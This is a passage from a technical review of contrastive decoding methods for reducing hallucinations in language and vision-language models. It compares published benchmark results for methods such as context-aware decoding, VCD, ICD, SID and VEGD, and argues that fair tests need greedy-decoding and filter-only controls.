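The reference prediction determines which errors a method can correct. Removing the passage or the image shows what the model would predict from its training alone. DoLa, short for Decoding by Contrasting Layers, instead keeps the whole input and contrasts the final layer's prediction with one computed from an earlier layer's activations. The idea is that factual knowledge is concentrated in particular layers, so a fact should gain probability as the computation passes through them. This might help a model recall what it learned in training, but it doesn't favor a supplied document.

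*Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), reports that DoLa's best layers vary between datasets. Developers therefore need test questions from their own task to choose the layers. The survey also describes a theoretical result that contrasting a large model with a small one, as the original method does, amounts to extrapolating towards an even larger, hypothetical model. This extrapolation can miss the most obvious answers, because the small model already gives them a high probability. Context-aware decoding has a similar weakness.

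### Removing the passage

*Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) introduced context-aware decoding with the example of a document saying that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. Given this document and asked how many World Cups Argentina has won, LLaMA still answered "Two", partly because its training data was out of date. "Two" would also be likely without the document, so subtracting the prediction made without it lowers the score of "Two" and raises that of "Three".

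They tested the method on NQ-Swap, a set of Natural Questions whose passages someone has altered to name a different answer, and on the same kind of question with unaltered passages. The baseline was greedy decoding, and α was 1. These are the percentages of answers that exactly matched the passage's answer, before and after adding the contrast:

| Model | Altered passage | Unaltered passage |
|---|---|---|
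| LLaMA 30B | 9.6% → 37.7% | 23.8% → 34.0% |
| GPT-Neo 20B | 16.1% → 36.8% | 22.8% → 32.1% |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 73.0% → 77.1% | 85.5% → 82.5% |

LLaMA's score on altered passages nearly quadrupled. But LLaMA and GPT-Neo had not been trained to follow instructions, and they did badly even when the passage agreed with what they had learned. FLAN-T5, which had been, already followed most passages, and it gained only 4 points on altered passages and lost 3 on unaltered ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to the dataset being part of FLAN-T5's training data, though newer models show the same pattern.

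For news summaries, they used an α of 0.5 and compared the method with sampling alone. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, LLaMA 30B's score on FactKB, an automatic measure of factual consistency, rose from 76.8 with sampling alone to 87.8 with the method. Both versions sampled from the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability, so some of this gain could come from the factor 1 + α, which makes the choices less random.

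Their formula has no plausibility filter. With the numbers in the invented example, greedy context-aware decoding would choose C.

### Weakening the image

*MAD* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind the image methods. When the picture is degraded, a word that depends on it should lose much of its score, while a word that comes from the language prior should keep its score. Subtracting the scores computed from the degraded picture therefore penalizes words that come from the prior.

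VCD degrades the image by mixing it with random noise:

noisy image = √a × original image + √(1 − a) × noise

The picture disappears as a falls from 1 to 0. M3ID leaves the image out entirely. SID instead uses the attention in the model's early layers to rank the image tokens, the pieces into which the model divides a picture, by importance. Its reference branch then keeps only the least important ones. Bendre and colleagues point out that SID takes less compute than a full second run, because the reference branch repeats only the later layers and processes far fewer image tokens.

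ICD changes the instruction rather than the image. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) put a role before the request, such as "You are a confused object detector". With this prefix, InstructBLIP named more objects that weren't in the picture, especially common objects and those that often appear together, such as forks and dining tables.

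The prefix would make a bad prompt on its own, but the change it causes in the model's probabilities can be useful. Suppose a picture shows a dog and no fork, and the main branch gives "fork" 40% and "dog" 35%. Adding the confusing prefix raises "fork" to 60% and lowers "dog" to 15%. With α = 1, the contrast then makes "dog" about three times as likely as "fork". The model only has to become wrong in a predictable way when told to be confused, so the method doesn't need it to follow an instruction to be accurate. If the prefix raised the probabilities of real and false objects by the same factor, subtracting the prefixed prediction would not help. If it lowered the probabilities of false objects more than those of real ones, ICD would make the answer worse.

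Encouraging prefixes, such as "You are an object detector to recognize every different object," also increased false objects. A prompt that sounds as if it should improve accuracy can therefore reduce it, at least in InstructBLIP, where the instruction influences which visual features reach the language model. ICD worked best when the misleading prefix went to the component that selects these features. The gains were smaller when the prefix went only to the language model, as it did in LLaVA-1.5, which lacks that component.

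Wang and colleagues compared ICD with plain sampling and with VCD, also sampled. These are their results for InstructBLIP on MSCOCO photographs, in percent:

| Measure | Plain sampling | VCD | ICD |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE accuracy, random version | 80.7 | 84.5 | 86.4 |
| POPE accuracy, adversarial version | 75.8 | 79.6 | 80.9 |
| CHAIR per object mentioned (lower is better) | 10.7 | 9.3 | 8.0 |
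| CHAIR per caption (lower is better) | 20.0 | 18.2 | 15.2 |

The baseline was weak because it sampled from the model's whole vocabulary, including very unlikely tokens that the filter (β = 0.1) excluded for VCD and ICD. The caption results also don't include object recall or caption length, so the captions may simply have mentioned fewer objects.

On MME, a broader set of questions about images, adding VCD to ICD improved answers about colors and posters but worsened answers about counting and positions.

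Video with sound needs more branches, because the picture can cause errors about the sound, and the reverse. In an example from Chung and colleagues, the model wrongly reports hearing a hammer that is visible in the video. Their method, MAD, runs the model on all four combinations of intact and degraded sound and picture. To set the contrast strengths, it first prompts the model with "To answer this question, which modality is needed (audio, video, or both)?" and uses the probabilities of the three replies. On two benchmarks of such errors, MAD improved Qwen2.5-Omni's results by 8.7% and 4.7%.

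### Context-aware decoding on newer text models

Newer models follow passages much better than LLaMA did, so context-aware decoding has less to correct. *Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this decoding method on six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. It also tested an evidence-only instruction, alone and combined with context-aware decoding. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) used the same baseline runs and added a method with two reference branches.

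The table shows average scores on two sets of questions with false passages, where the right answer is the one the passage gives, and on three sets with ordinary passages. All the methods used sampling. The table also shows how many tokens each method processed, including the prompt, relative to plain sampling.

| Method | False passages | Ordinary passages | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 | 1.00 |
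| Evidence-only instruction | 62.5 | 74.6 | 1.03 |
| Context-aware decoding | 68.1 | 72.6 | 1.18 |
| Instruction and context-aware decoding | 69.9 | 71.1 | 1.21 |
| Contrast with the opposite instruction | 66.0 | 74.7 | 2.01 |
| Two reference branches | 67.4 | 75.5 | 3.1 |
| Accept or repair | 72.8 | 77.0 | 1.71 |

Context-aware decoding improved results on false passages more than three times as much as the instruction did, but it lowered scores on ordinary passages. Of the first four methods, using both together gave the largest gain on false passages and the largest loss on ordinary ones. The instruction alone caused almost no loss of accuracy and required almost no extra computation.

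Less random sampling doesn't explain the gain. Lee, Park and Lim lowered the temperature to 0.3 without contrast, and the average score over both kinds of passage rose by only 0.2 points. When they repeated the comparison with greedy decoding on the Llama and Mistral models, context-aware decoding raised the score on false passages from 55.9 to 65.8 and lowered it on ordinary ones from 72.3 to 69.0.

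The loss follows from the formula. Suppose the passage confirms what the model already remembers, so both branches give the right answer a probability of 90%. A wrong reply has a probability of 5% in the main branch and 0.1% in the reference branch. With α = 1, the wrong reply scores higher because the passage raised its probability but not that of the right answer. The plausibility filter would exclude this wrong reply, since 5% is less than a tenth of 90%. In one real case, a passage gave the years in which the US hockey team won Olympic gold. Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly with plain sampling, but context-aware decoding made it reply "not provided".

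Across all the ordinary passages, context-aware decoding corrected 15.0% of the wrong answers and made 7.1% of the right ones wrong. The overall effect was negative because far more answers were right to begin with. Strengthening the contrast by doubling α from 1 to 2 increased the loss on these passages from 2.1 points to 7.7.

### Contrasting the instruction and the passage separately

Removing the passage from a prompt also means removing the instruction to use it. Lee, Park and Lim measured the effects of the passage and the instruction separately. They either replaced the instruction with "Answer the question using your own knowledge and ignore the passage", or kept it and swapped in a passage about something else. They then checked how far the average log probability per token of the model's original answer fell.

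With false passages, swapping the passage lowered the log-probability per token by 7.2 in the median model, which makes each token more than a thousand times less likely. Reversing the instruction lowered it by 0.37, or a factor of about 1.4. With the original, true passages, reversing the instruction lowered it by only 0.15. The wording had much less influence than the passage, but its influence was greater when the passage conflicted with the model's memory. The figures for the instruction probably overstate the effect of adding an ordinary evidence-only instruction, because the comparison was with an instruction to do the opposite.

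The results suggest using a strong contrast for the instruction and a weaker one for the passage. Lee, Park and Lim's method subtracts two reference predictions, one made with the opposite instruction (strength 1) and one made with an unrelated passage (strength 0.5). It kept most of context-aware decoding's gain on false passages and slightly improved results on ordinary ones.

A stricter prompt still helped, though less with the two-branch method than with plain sampling. On NQ-Swap, replacing the ordinary instruction with one to answer "using only the passage, even if the passage contradicts what you know" raised plain sampling's score by 3.4 points, from 56.9 to 60.3, and the two-branch method's by 1.9 points, from 64.9 to 66.8.

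### Deciding when to use the contrast

Accept or repair, the method with the best results in the table, avoids changing answers that already appear to follow the passage. It first samples an ordinary answer and checks whether the same words occur in the passage. If they do, it keeps the answer. Otherwise it tries context-aware decoding, and then a contrast with the opposite instruction, until an answer passes the check. It also rejects some answers that the model gives without the passage. On ordinary passages, this procedure made only 4 of 24,639 correct answers wrong.

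The check suits short answers copied from a text. It doesn't test whether the copied words answer the question, so a name from the wrong sentence would pass. But it accounts for much of the improvement. Lee and colleagues replaced the contrastive retries with ordinary samples from the evidence-only prompt, and this version still averaged better than context-aware decoding, with or without the strict instruction.

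Tao and Agrawal (2026) got less favorable results from the contrast in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*. They used greedy decoding throughout, and their prompt already told the model to answer "Using only the references above". They tested false passages and near misses, such as a passage that mentions only a nearby year. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini judged correct, without and with context-aware decoding. The correct answer is the one the passage gives when the passage is false, and the true answer when the passage is a near miss.

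| Model | False passage | Near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.2% → 64.0% | 51.3% → 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.8% → 71.0% | 57.8% → 29.8% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 62.0% → 63.9% | 52.8% → 41.0% |

When they required an exact match instead, the results on false passages fell slightly for all three models. Lee, Park and Lim found larger gains, of about 10 points on NQ-Swap with greedy decoding, and also found an improvement with exact matching. The evidence-only wording may have limited how much the contrast could improve the results, but the strict instruction in the other studies did not have this effect. The models and other parts of the prompts also differed, so the cause isn't clear.

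The losses on near misses matter more for preventing unsupported answers. The contrast favors whatever the passage makes more likely, and a passage that mentions 1978 makes "1978" more likely even if it doesn't answer the question. The model's remembered answer would also be unsupported under an evidence-only rule, but replacing it with a wrong date from the passage is no improvement. The model should abstain, but these prompts did not offer that option, and getting it to abstain requires other methods.

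Tao and Agrawal's remedy compares the model's predictions with and without the passage at each token. If the two largely agree and the prediction without the passage is confident, it uses that prediction. Otherwise, it uses the prediction with the passage if that one is confident. It contrasts the two only when neither rule applies, which happened for about 1% to 2% of tokens. This did better than context-aware decoding on nearly all of their tests. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, however, it scored 60.6 on false passages and 74.8 on ordinary ones, almost the same as plain sampling. Its benefit evidently depends on the setting, and Tao and Agrawal had chosen its confidence thresholds using some of their own test questions.

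### Access and cost

All of these methods need the next-token probabilities from both branches at every step. Anyone running an open-weight model can get them, but many commercial interfaces return only text or withhold most of the probabilities. Tao and Agrawal therefore had to leave GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2 out of their decoding tests. DoLa and SID also need access to the model's internal layers. An evidence-only instruction can be used with any model that accepts a prompt.

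The reference branch also adds computation. In the table above, context-aware decoding processed only 18% more tokens than plain sampling, because its reference prompt leaves out the passage and the answers were short. The overhead grows with the length of the answer, since both branches process every new token. A reference that keeps a full-length passage roughly doubles the computation from the start. Lee, Park and Lim's two references made generation take 3.1 times as long.

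## Does the contrast itself reduce false objects in image answers?

Contrastive decoding improves scores on several image tests, but the higher scores don't prove that subtracting the reference branch helped. The plausibility filter also makes word choice less random, and the subtraction may make a model more likely to answer "Yes". Either effect could raise scores without making the model better at telling real objects from false ones.

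### The case for the contrast

Supporters argue that a model's prediction from a degraded picture shows which objects it tends to invent. *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (Lee, Tsai and Chiu, 2024) compared four ways to alter the picture: adding noise (as in VCD), removing the picture entirely (as in M3ID), shrinking it to 1/32 of its width and height before enlarging it again, and using an image-editing program to insert the object named in the question. Across three older models and two sets of yes/no questions, average accuracy rose from 78.5% to 81.0% with noise, 82.4% with shrinking and 83.3% with all four combined.

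A picture edited to include the object in the question is the most targeted of these references. If a question asks about a dog that isn't there, the edit adds one, and subtracting the model's prediction for the edited picture makes "Yes" less likely. If the dog is already there, the edit should change little. On the adversarial version of POPE, this method raised InstructBLIP's accuracy from 75.2% to 82.9%, but LLaVA-1.5's only from 78.8% to 81.1%.

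Lee and colleagues also counted how many wrong answers the contrast corrected and how many correct answers it made wrong, using greedy decoding. With InstructBLIP, all four references corrected more answers than they made wrong, but each introduced some errors, and noise and shrinking introduced more than the other two. The researchers warn that these new errors could mislead users. The net gain could also come from a shift toward "Yes". If a model is too reluctant to say "Yes", anything that makes it say "Yes" more often will correct more answers than it makes wrong.

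The view that contrastive decoding reduces false objects is still common. Wang and colleagues, for example, write in their 2026 survey of decoding methods that recent studies have shown that it works.

### More "Yes" answers, right and wrong

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argue that the contrast doesn't reduce false objects. They first compared answers on POPE with and without VCD, using greedy decoding for both. With LLaVA-1.5 7B, VCD mostly changed "No" to "Yes". On the random version with MSCOCO photographs, where the model leaned towards "No", accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On the adversarial version with photographs from GQA, where the model already leaned towards "Yes", accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

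They then dropped the contrast and added "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. This instruction contains no information about the picture, but it produced gains similar to those of contrastive decoding.

Half of POPE's questions are about objects that are present, so we can work out both kinds of error from the published figures:

present objects found = accuracy + share of "Yes" answers − 50%

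absent objects claimed = share of "Yes" answers − accuracy + 50%

The last two columns below come from these formulas.

| Test and model | Method | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | Present objects found | Absent objects claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO random, LLaVA-1.5 7B | Greedy | 87.1% | 39.2% | 76.3% | 2.1% |
| | VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 85.0% | 7.8% |
| | "Answer Yes if possible" | 87.6% | 40.2% | 77.8% | 2.6% |
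| MSCOCO random, LLaVA-1.5 13B | Greedy | 86.7% | 38.7% | 75.4% | 2.0% |
| | VCD | 89.2% | 44.4% | 83.6% | 5.2% |
| | "Answer Yes if possible" | 90.2% | 45.7% | 85.9% | 5.5% |
| GQA adversarial, LLaVA-1.5 7B | Greedy | 80.9% | 54.0% | 84.9% | 23.1% |
| | VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% | 91.3% | 35.3% |
| | "Answer Yes if possible" | 80.5% | 55.9% | 86.4% | 25.4% |

On the MSCOCO questions, VCD raised the 7B model's accuracy but more than tripled the share of absent objects that it wrongly identified as present. The accuracy gain came entirely from finding more of the objects that were there. This may be a worthwhile trade, but VCD is meant to reduce false objects. The added sentence had a weaker effect than VCD on the 7B model and a slightly stronger effect on the 13B model.

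The noisy reference also behaved differently from what the theory predicts. With only the noisy picture, the 7B model answered "Yes" for 54.9% of the present objects in the MSCOCO test and 1.5% of the absent ones, calculated with the same formulas. It gave slightly fewer false "Yes" answers than with the clear picture but missed many more objects that were present. Because its predictions from the noisy picture lean towards "No", subtracting them pushes the final answer towards "Yes".

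One of Yin and colleagues' examples shows the same thing. LLaVA wrongly counted four uncut fruits in a picture. As they added noise to the picture, its count dropped to three, two and then zero, but with VCD it still answered four. They suggest that the model had trouble recognizing which fruits were uncut, an error that weakening the language prior would not fix.

The direction of the shift depends on the model and the reference. Lee and colleagues found that LLaVA tended to answer "No" when shown altered pictures, while InstructBLIP tended to answer "Yes", so subtracting the same kind of reference could shift the two models' answers in opposite directions.

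This matters for judging instructions as well as decoding methods. Suppose a prompt tells the 7B model to say "Yes" only if it can clearly see the object. On the MSCOCO questions, the model already misses 24% of the present objects and wrongly says "Yes" to only 2% of the absent ones, so more caution would probably lower its accuracy. On the GQA questions, it wrongly says "Yes" to 23% of the absent objects, so the same caution could raise its accuracy. POPE accuracy could therefore make the same prompt look harmful or helpful depending on the photographs. We need both error rates to tell whether a prompt improves recognition or only changes how often the model says "Yes".

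### What the filter does on its own

Many studies of contrastive decoding use sampling, which is a poor choice for yes/no questions. In an example from Yin and colleagues, LLaVA correctly gives "No" a probability of 91.2% when asked about a cell phone, but sampling still produces "Yes" 8.8% of the time. The plausibility filter removes "Yes" because 8.8% is less than a tenth of 91.2%, so the model answers "No" every time, even without any contrast.

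They therefore tested sampling with the filter alone. On the popular and adversarial versions with GQA photographs, this improved LLaVA 7B's accuracy by 1.3 and 1.2 points, compared with 1.4 and 1.3 for VCD. On the random version, the filter accounted for less of the gain:

| Method, random version | GQA | MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| Sampling with the filter | 85.4% | 85.4% |
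| VCD with sampling | 86.6% | 87.8% |
| Greedy decoding | 89.4% | 87.1% |

Yin and colleagues are only partly right that the filter reduces sampling to an approximation of greedy search at the usual setting. With two possible answers and β = 0.1, the filter removes the less likely one only when its probability is below about 9%. An answer with a probability of 30% can still be sampled, which explains why filtered sampling still performs worse than greedy decoding.

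The result also suggests that Lee, Tsai and Chiu's method may do no better than plain greedy decoding. Their LLaVA baseline scored 83.2% on the random version of POPE, close to Yin and colleagues' result for sampling. Their best combination of four references scored 87.2%, 85.6% and 82.4% on the three versions of POPE. Greedy decoding scored 87.1%, 85.8% and 83.6% in Yin and colleagues' tests on MSCOCO, although the two studies' set-ups may have differed.

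For captions, the cleanest comparison again uses greedy decoding both with and without the contrast. The share of LLaVA's captions with a false object rose from 21.6% to 25.4% when Yin and colleagues added VCD, and to 24.9% when they added SID. They didn't report object recall or caption length, so some of the extra errors may have come from more detailed captions.

### Does the adjustment depend on whether the answer is wrong?

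Bendre and colleagues measured how much each method changed LLaVA 7B's score for "Yes" minus its score for "No" on 9,000 POPE questions about MSCOCO photographs. The model's "Yes" answers were correct 3,453 times and wrong about 260 times. A useful contrast should lower the score difference for the wrong "Yes" answers and change it little for the correct ones.

| Method | Average change, wrong "Yes" | Average change, right "Yes" | Wrong "Yes" answers pushed further towards "Yes" |
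|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% |
| SID | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% |
| ICD | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% |

VCD strengthened nearly all the wrong answers, almost as much as the right ones. ICD usually weakened wrong answers, as intended, but a change of 0.17 would rarely reverse one because the model's typical lead for "Yes" was 3.16. SID was more selective, strengthening right answers about twice as much as wrong ones.

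Failing to find selectivity could also mean that the test wasn't sensitive enough. To check this, Bendre and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's activations whether the object was present, and used it to build an artificial adjustment that lowers "Yes" when the object is probably absent. On their selectivity scale, which runs from 0.5 (no better than chance) to 1, the artificial adjustment scored 0.89, VCD 0.52, ICD 0.64 and SID 0.69. By mixing a small amount of the artificial adjustment into VCD's, they also showed that the test would have detected a selective effect one twenty-fourth the size of VCD's average change.

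Another control replaced each method's varying adjustments with their average, so every question got the same adjustment. If the adjustments carried useful information about individual pictures, accuracy should have fallen. With VCD it rose from 85.0% to 86.5%, and with SID from 85.9% to 86.4%. Only ICD lost accuracy, by 0.1 points. The best single constant reached 86.9%, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding. That constant has an unfair advantage over the averages because the researchers chose it using the same questions they tested it on.

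SID beat greedy decoding by 0.4 points here, so its adjustments may contain some useful information. However, a constant push towards "Yes" worked better.

### Captions with the contrast removed

Bendre and colleagues also had three models describe 500 MSCOCO photographs. The table shows the percentage of captions that mention at least one false object. VCD, SID and the filter-only control all used sampling with β = 0.1.

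| Method | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Filter alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding did best with every model. For the two newer models, the filter alone gave most of that benefit, and adding a contrast removed much of it. SID beat the filter on LLaVA, but a rate near 50% measured on 500 captions has a margin of error of about four points.

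The researchers then kept the filter but replaced the contrast's adjustments with random numbers of the same average and spread. With noise matched to VCD, 51.4% of LLaVA's captions had a false object, and with noise matched to SID, 51.5% did. These results were better than VCD's and about the same as SID's. They were also better than the filter's alone. There is no obvious reason for noise to help, so this is another sign that gaps of a couple of points may be chance.

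Bendre and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of the model's internal layers covers only one model on one benchmark. They leave open whether larger models behave the same way and whether the internal findings apply to free-form descriptions. They also note that CHAIR covers a limited list of objects. The caption results don't include object recall or caption length, so greedy decoding may have avoided some errors by mentioning fewer objects.

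*Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing recall figures. Each cell shows the percentage of captions with a false object, followed by object recall.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 46.6 / 79.6 | 33.0 / 64.7 | 50.8 / 75.7 |
| VCD | 53.8 / 80.0 | 42.6 / 69.9 | 59.2 / 74.8 |
| M3ID | 56.2 / 82.2 | 40.8 / 65.2 | 69.8 / 74.0 |

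VCD and M3ID increased false objects in all three models. VCD raised LLaVA-NeXT's recall of real objects by about 5 points, but both methods slightly lowered InstructBLIP's recall. Fazli and colleagues specify greedy decoding only for the baseline, so VCD and M3ID may have used sampling, which could account for part of the difference.

### A test of the contrast before filtering

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) give the most substantial response to these criticisms in *CONCOR*. They accept much of the criticism about measurement but find large differences between methods. They showed models 2,000 photographs and asked which one of five objects was visible in each. They rotated the options through all five positions and counted an answer as correct if the model was right at least three times out of five. This format removes the bias towards "Yes", and testing at a fixed point in the answer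 prevents earlier words from affecting the result.

Their main measure is how much the contrast changes a real object's lead over the false ones, before any filtering:

change in lead = α × (change for the real object − average change for the false objects)

Here "change" means an object's score in the main branch minus its score in the reference branch. The results are for LLaVA-1.5 7B with α = 1. In the AvisC method, the reference branch keeps only the parts of the image that receive unusually high attention.

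| Method | Questions where the real object gained | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers broken | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | – | – | – | 71.1% |
| VCD | 41.6% | 62 | 100 | 69.2% |
| ICD | 93.6% | 135 | 8 | 77.5% |
| SID | 74.7% | 288 | 81 | 81.5% |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 255 | 15 | 83.1% |

VCD again made results worse, lowering accuracy in all four models tested with these questions. SID and AvisC raised accuracy in all four. ICD helped the two LLaVA models but hurt both versions of InstructBLIP, even though the original ICD study reported gains for that model.

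*CONCOR* also shows a weakness in one of Bendre and colleagues' arguments. They found that contrasts usually raised the scores of false objects in captions and took this as evidence against the method, but a word's probability depends on its score relative to those of other words. In the answers it corrected, AvisC raised the real object's score by 17.4 and the strongest false object's by 16.2, so the real object still gained on the false one. The POPE result for VCD doesn't have this problem, because it compares "Yes" directly with "No".

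The large gains for ICD, SID and AvisC still need a comparison with greedy decoding, which Chen and colleagues didn't include. A contrast that only strengthened the model's existing preferences would also favor the real object on most questions, because the model usually prefers it already. With sampling, this alone would correct many wrong answers and make few right ones wrong. Requiring three correct attempts out of five reduces the effect of chance but doesn't remove it.

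POPE results suggest how much the decoding method could matter. In Chen and colleagues' test with sampling, AvisC raised the share of present objects that LLaVA found from 74.4% to 76.0%, and lowered the share of absent objects it claimed were present from 8.1% to 7.0%. The same model did better than this with greedy decoding and no contrast in Bendre and colleagues' test on the same kinds of question, where it found 76.7% of present objects and claimed 5.7% of absent ones.

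Choosing correctly among five objects also doesn't guarantee better descriptions. On AMBER, AvisC slightly raised the share of LLaVA's descriptions with a false object, from 46.4% to 48.0%. SID lowered it to 39.0% and increased coverage from 50.7% to 52.2%, which is the best evidence here that a contrast can reduce false objects without making descriptions sparser. However, the baseline again used sampling. With greedy decoding and somewhat different settings, Fazli and colleagues got 31.3%, with coverage of 48.7%.

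### A newer method that controls where the model looks

*Contrast Where It Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more selective contrast, Visual Evidence-Guided Decoding (VEGD). VEGD uses the model's attention to locate the part of the picture relevant to the question, and covers that part in the reference image. While the model answers, VEGD directs the attention of both branches to that same place. It subtracts the reference prediction when the two branches' predictions differ strongly, and adds it when they are similar.

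The method is partly a response to errors that don't come from the language prior. Li and colleagues took 136 cases in which LLaVA reported an object that wasn't in the image, and covered a different object that it seemed to be attending to. This corrected 23.5% of the errors, while covering an unrelated area of the same size corrected 2.2%. The model had apparently mistaken one object for another.

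VEGD's results look strong. LLaVA's average accuracy on the MSCOCO version of POPE rose from 80.6% to 85.9%. Judging by the published precision and F1, the share of absent objects that LLaVA said were present fell from about 25% to 14%, while the share of present objects it found hardly changed, so the improvement does not come only from answering "No" more often. In captions of up to 128 tokens, the share that mentioned a false object fell from 53.0% to 48.4%, and object recall rose from 71.1% to 78.6%. False objects also became less common in the captions of five newer models.

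But the baseline was sampling at full randomness, and the study includes neither greedy decoding nor a filter-only control. Both controls are especially important for VEGD because its filter is stricter than usual (β = 0.4) and, when the branches agree, it adds three times the reference scores to the main ones. If the two sets of scores are identical, this multiplies every score by four, which is the same as lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.25. For many words, VEGD must therefore be close to greedy decoding.

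Other studies report similar caption results with greedy decoding. For LLaVA-1.5 7B, the share of captions with a false object was 46.6% in Fazli and colleagues' test, with recall of 79.6%, and 50.0% in Bendre and colleagues'. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) reports 47.9%. VEGD's 48.4% is within this range, and its recall of 78.6% is close to that in Fazli and colleagues' test. Prompts and length limits differed, so the comparison can't rule out a benefit from VEGD, but its advantage over greedy decoding remains unproven. Li and colleagues cite neither of the two critical studies.

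Some methods do beat greedy decoding in a direct comparison. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* adjusts the model's attention without subtracting a second prediction. Added to greedy decoding, it roughly halved the share of LLaVA's captions with a false object, to 24.2%. Contrasts can also help with audio. In *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (2026), one contrast raised Qwen2.5-Omni's average on a set of audio questions from 69.6% with greedy decoding to 82.7%, but it raised another model's average by only 1.1 points and lowered a third model's score on a different test.

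### What a fair test must include

A fair test compares greedy decoding with and without the contrast. A test that compares only sampling with and without the contrast can't show whether greedy decoding alone would bring the same benefit. *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (2026), which proposes another decoding method, includes a greedy comparison for this reason. If an application needs sampling, the test should also compare sampling with and without the contrast at the same temperature.

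It also needs a control with the filter and no contrast, at the same β. If a method multiplies the scores, as VEGD does, the control should use a matching temperature. Tests with random adjustments or a constant push can then show whether the contrast's details matter.

For yes/no questions, researchers should report either accuracy and the share of "Yes" answers, or separate error rates for present and absent objects. They should use more than one set of questions, since a model may lean towards "No" on one and "Yes" on another. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) also found a biased share of "Yes" answers, particularly on questions based on the question-answering datasets GQA and A-OKVQA.

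Finally, the test must count the answers that the method changes from right to wrong as well as those it corrects. For captions, the equivalent is object recall, reported with caption length. A method passes if it produces fewer false objects than greedy decoding while keeping about as many real ones. VCD, the most thoroughly tested method, does not pass. SID and AvisC show some signs of a useful contrast, but they and VEGD still need this comparison.

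## Instructions to report only what an image shows

Developers could simply ask a model to describe only what is visible in an image, before trying to correct its captions with a second prediction. Bangde and Roy (2026), in *Instruction-Evidence Contrastive Dual-Stream Decoding for Grounded Vision-Language Reasoning*, tried this with LLaVA-1.5 7B as a control for IECD2, a decoding method that runs the model on two prompts at once and mixes the two predictions of each word. For captions, the ordinary prompt was "Describe the image in detail." and the evidence-only prompt was "Describe ONLY what is clearly visible in the image. Do not guess."

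They used each prompt alone and then both together on MSCOCO photographs:

| Prompt | Captions with a false object | False objects / all objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.48% | 3.12% |
| Evidence-only | 3.16% | 2.30% |
| Both, mixed | 2.96% | 2.25% |

The wording alone lowered the share of captions with a false object by 1.32 percentage points, and the full method lowered it by 1.52. The wording accounted for about 87% of the reduction, or 94% on the second measure. Bangde and Roy's main results are averages over five random samples of 500 photographs. If the figures in the table are too, the first column corresponds to 112, 79 and 74 captions out of 2,500. Mixing the prompts then left only five fewer captions with a false object than changing the wording did, a difference that could easily be chance. Mixing also takes as long as running both prompts separately, while the evidence-only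 prompt adds only a few tokens to the input.

It isn't clear which change in wording made the difference. The evidence-only prompt restricts the caption to what is visible and bans guessing, but it also drops the request for detail. Dropping that request could matter a great deal, since LLaVA's error rate nearly doubled in Li and colleagues' test when a different prompt produced longer captions. Adding the restriction and the ban to the ordinary prompt while keeping "in detail" would separate their effect from that of dropping the request.

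Bangde and Roy describe the evidence-only captions as overly conservative. In their example, the model gives low probabilities to plausible actions such as playing and running. But they report neither object recall nor caption length for this prompt, so we don't know how much correct detail it removed.

### How the two prompts are mixed

Let p(w) be a word's probability with the ordinary prompt and e(w) its probability with the evidence-only prompt. IECD2 combines them in a weighted geometric mean:

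mixed probability of w ∝ p(w)^g × e(w)^(1 − g)

The weight g depends on how much the two branches disagree:

D = Σ [p(w) − e(w)] × log[p(w) / e(w)], summed over all words

g = 1 / (1 + exp(3D))

If the branches agree completely, D is 0 and each branch gets half the weight. As they diverge, g falls towards 0 and the weight shifts to the evidence-only branch.

In an invented example, a picture shows a plate and a cup but no fork, and the model has only three possible next words. The example leaves out a small temperature adjustment. D is 0.43, so g is 0.22, and the ordinary prompt gets 22% of the weight. The last column shows the result of applying contrastive decoding to the same two predictions, with the evidence-only prompt as the main branch and the ordinary prompt as the reference.

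| Next word | Ordinary | Evidence-only | IECD2 | Contrast, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fork | 50% | 20% | 25% | 6% |
| plate | 40% | 60% | 57% | 65% |
| cup | 10% | 20% | 18% | 29% |

Greedy decoding would choose "fork" with the ordinary prompt and "plate" with any of the other three, but IECD2 makes "fork" slightly more likely than the evidence-only prompt does. In the general formula for contrastive decoding, its α is negative (equal to −g), so it pulls the evidence-only prediction back towards the ordinary one. Despite its name, it doesn't subtract one prediction from the other. This makes sense as a way to recover lost detail, but it gives less reason to expect fewer false objects than with the evidence-only prompt alone, and the measured difference was tiny.

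### The claimed reduction of over 85%

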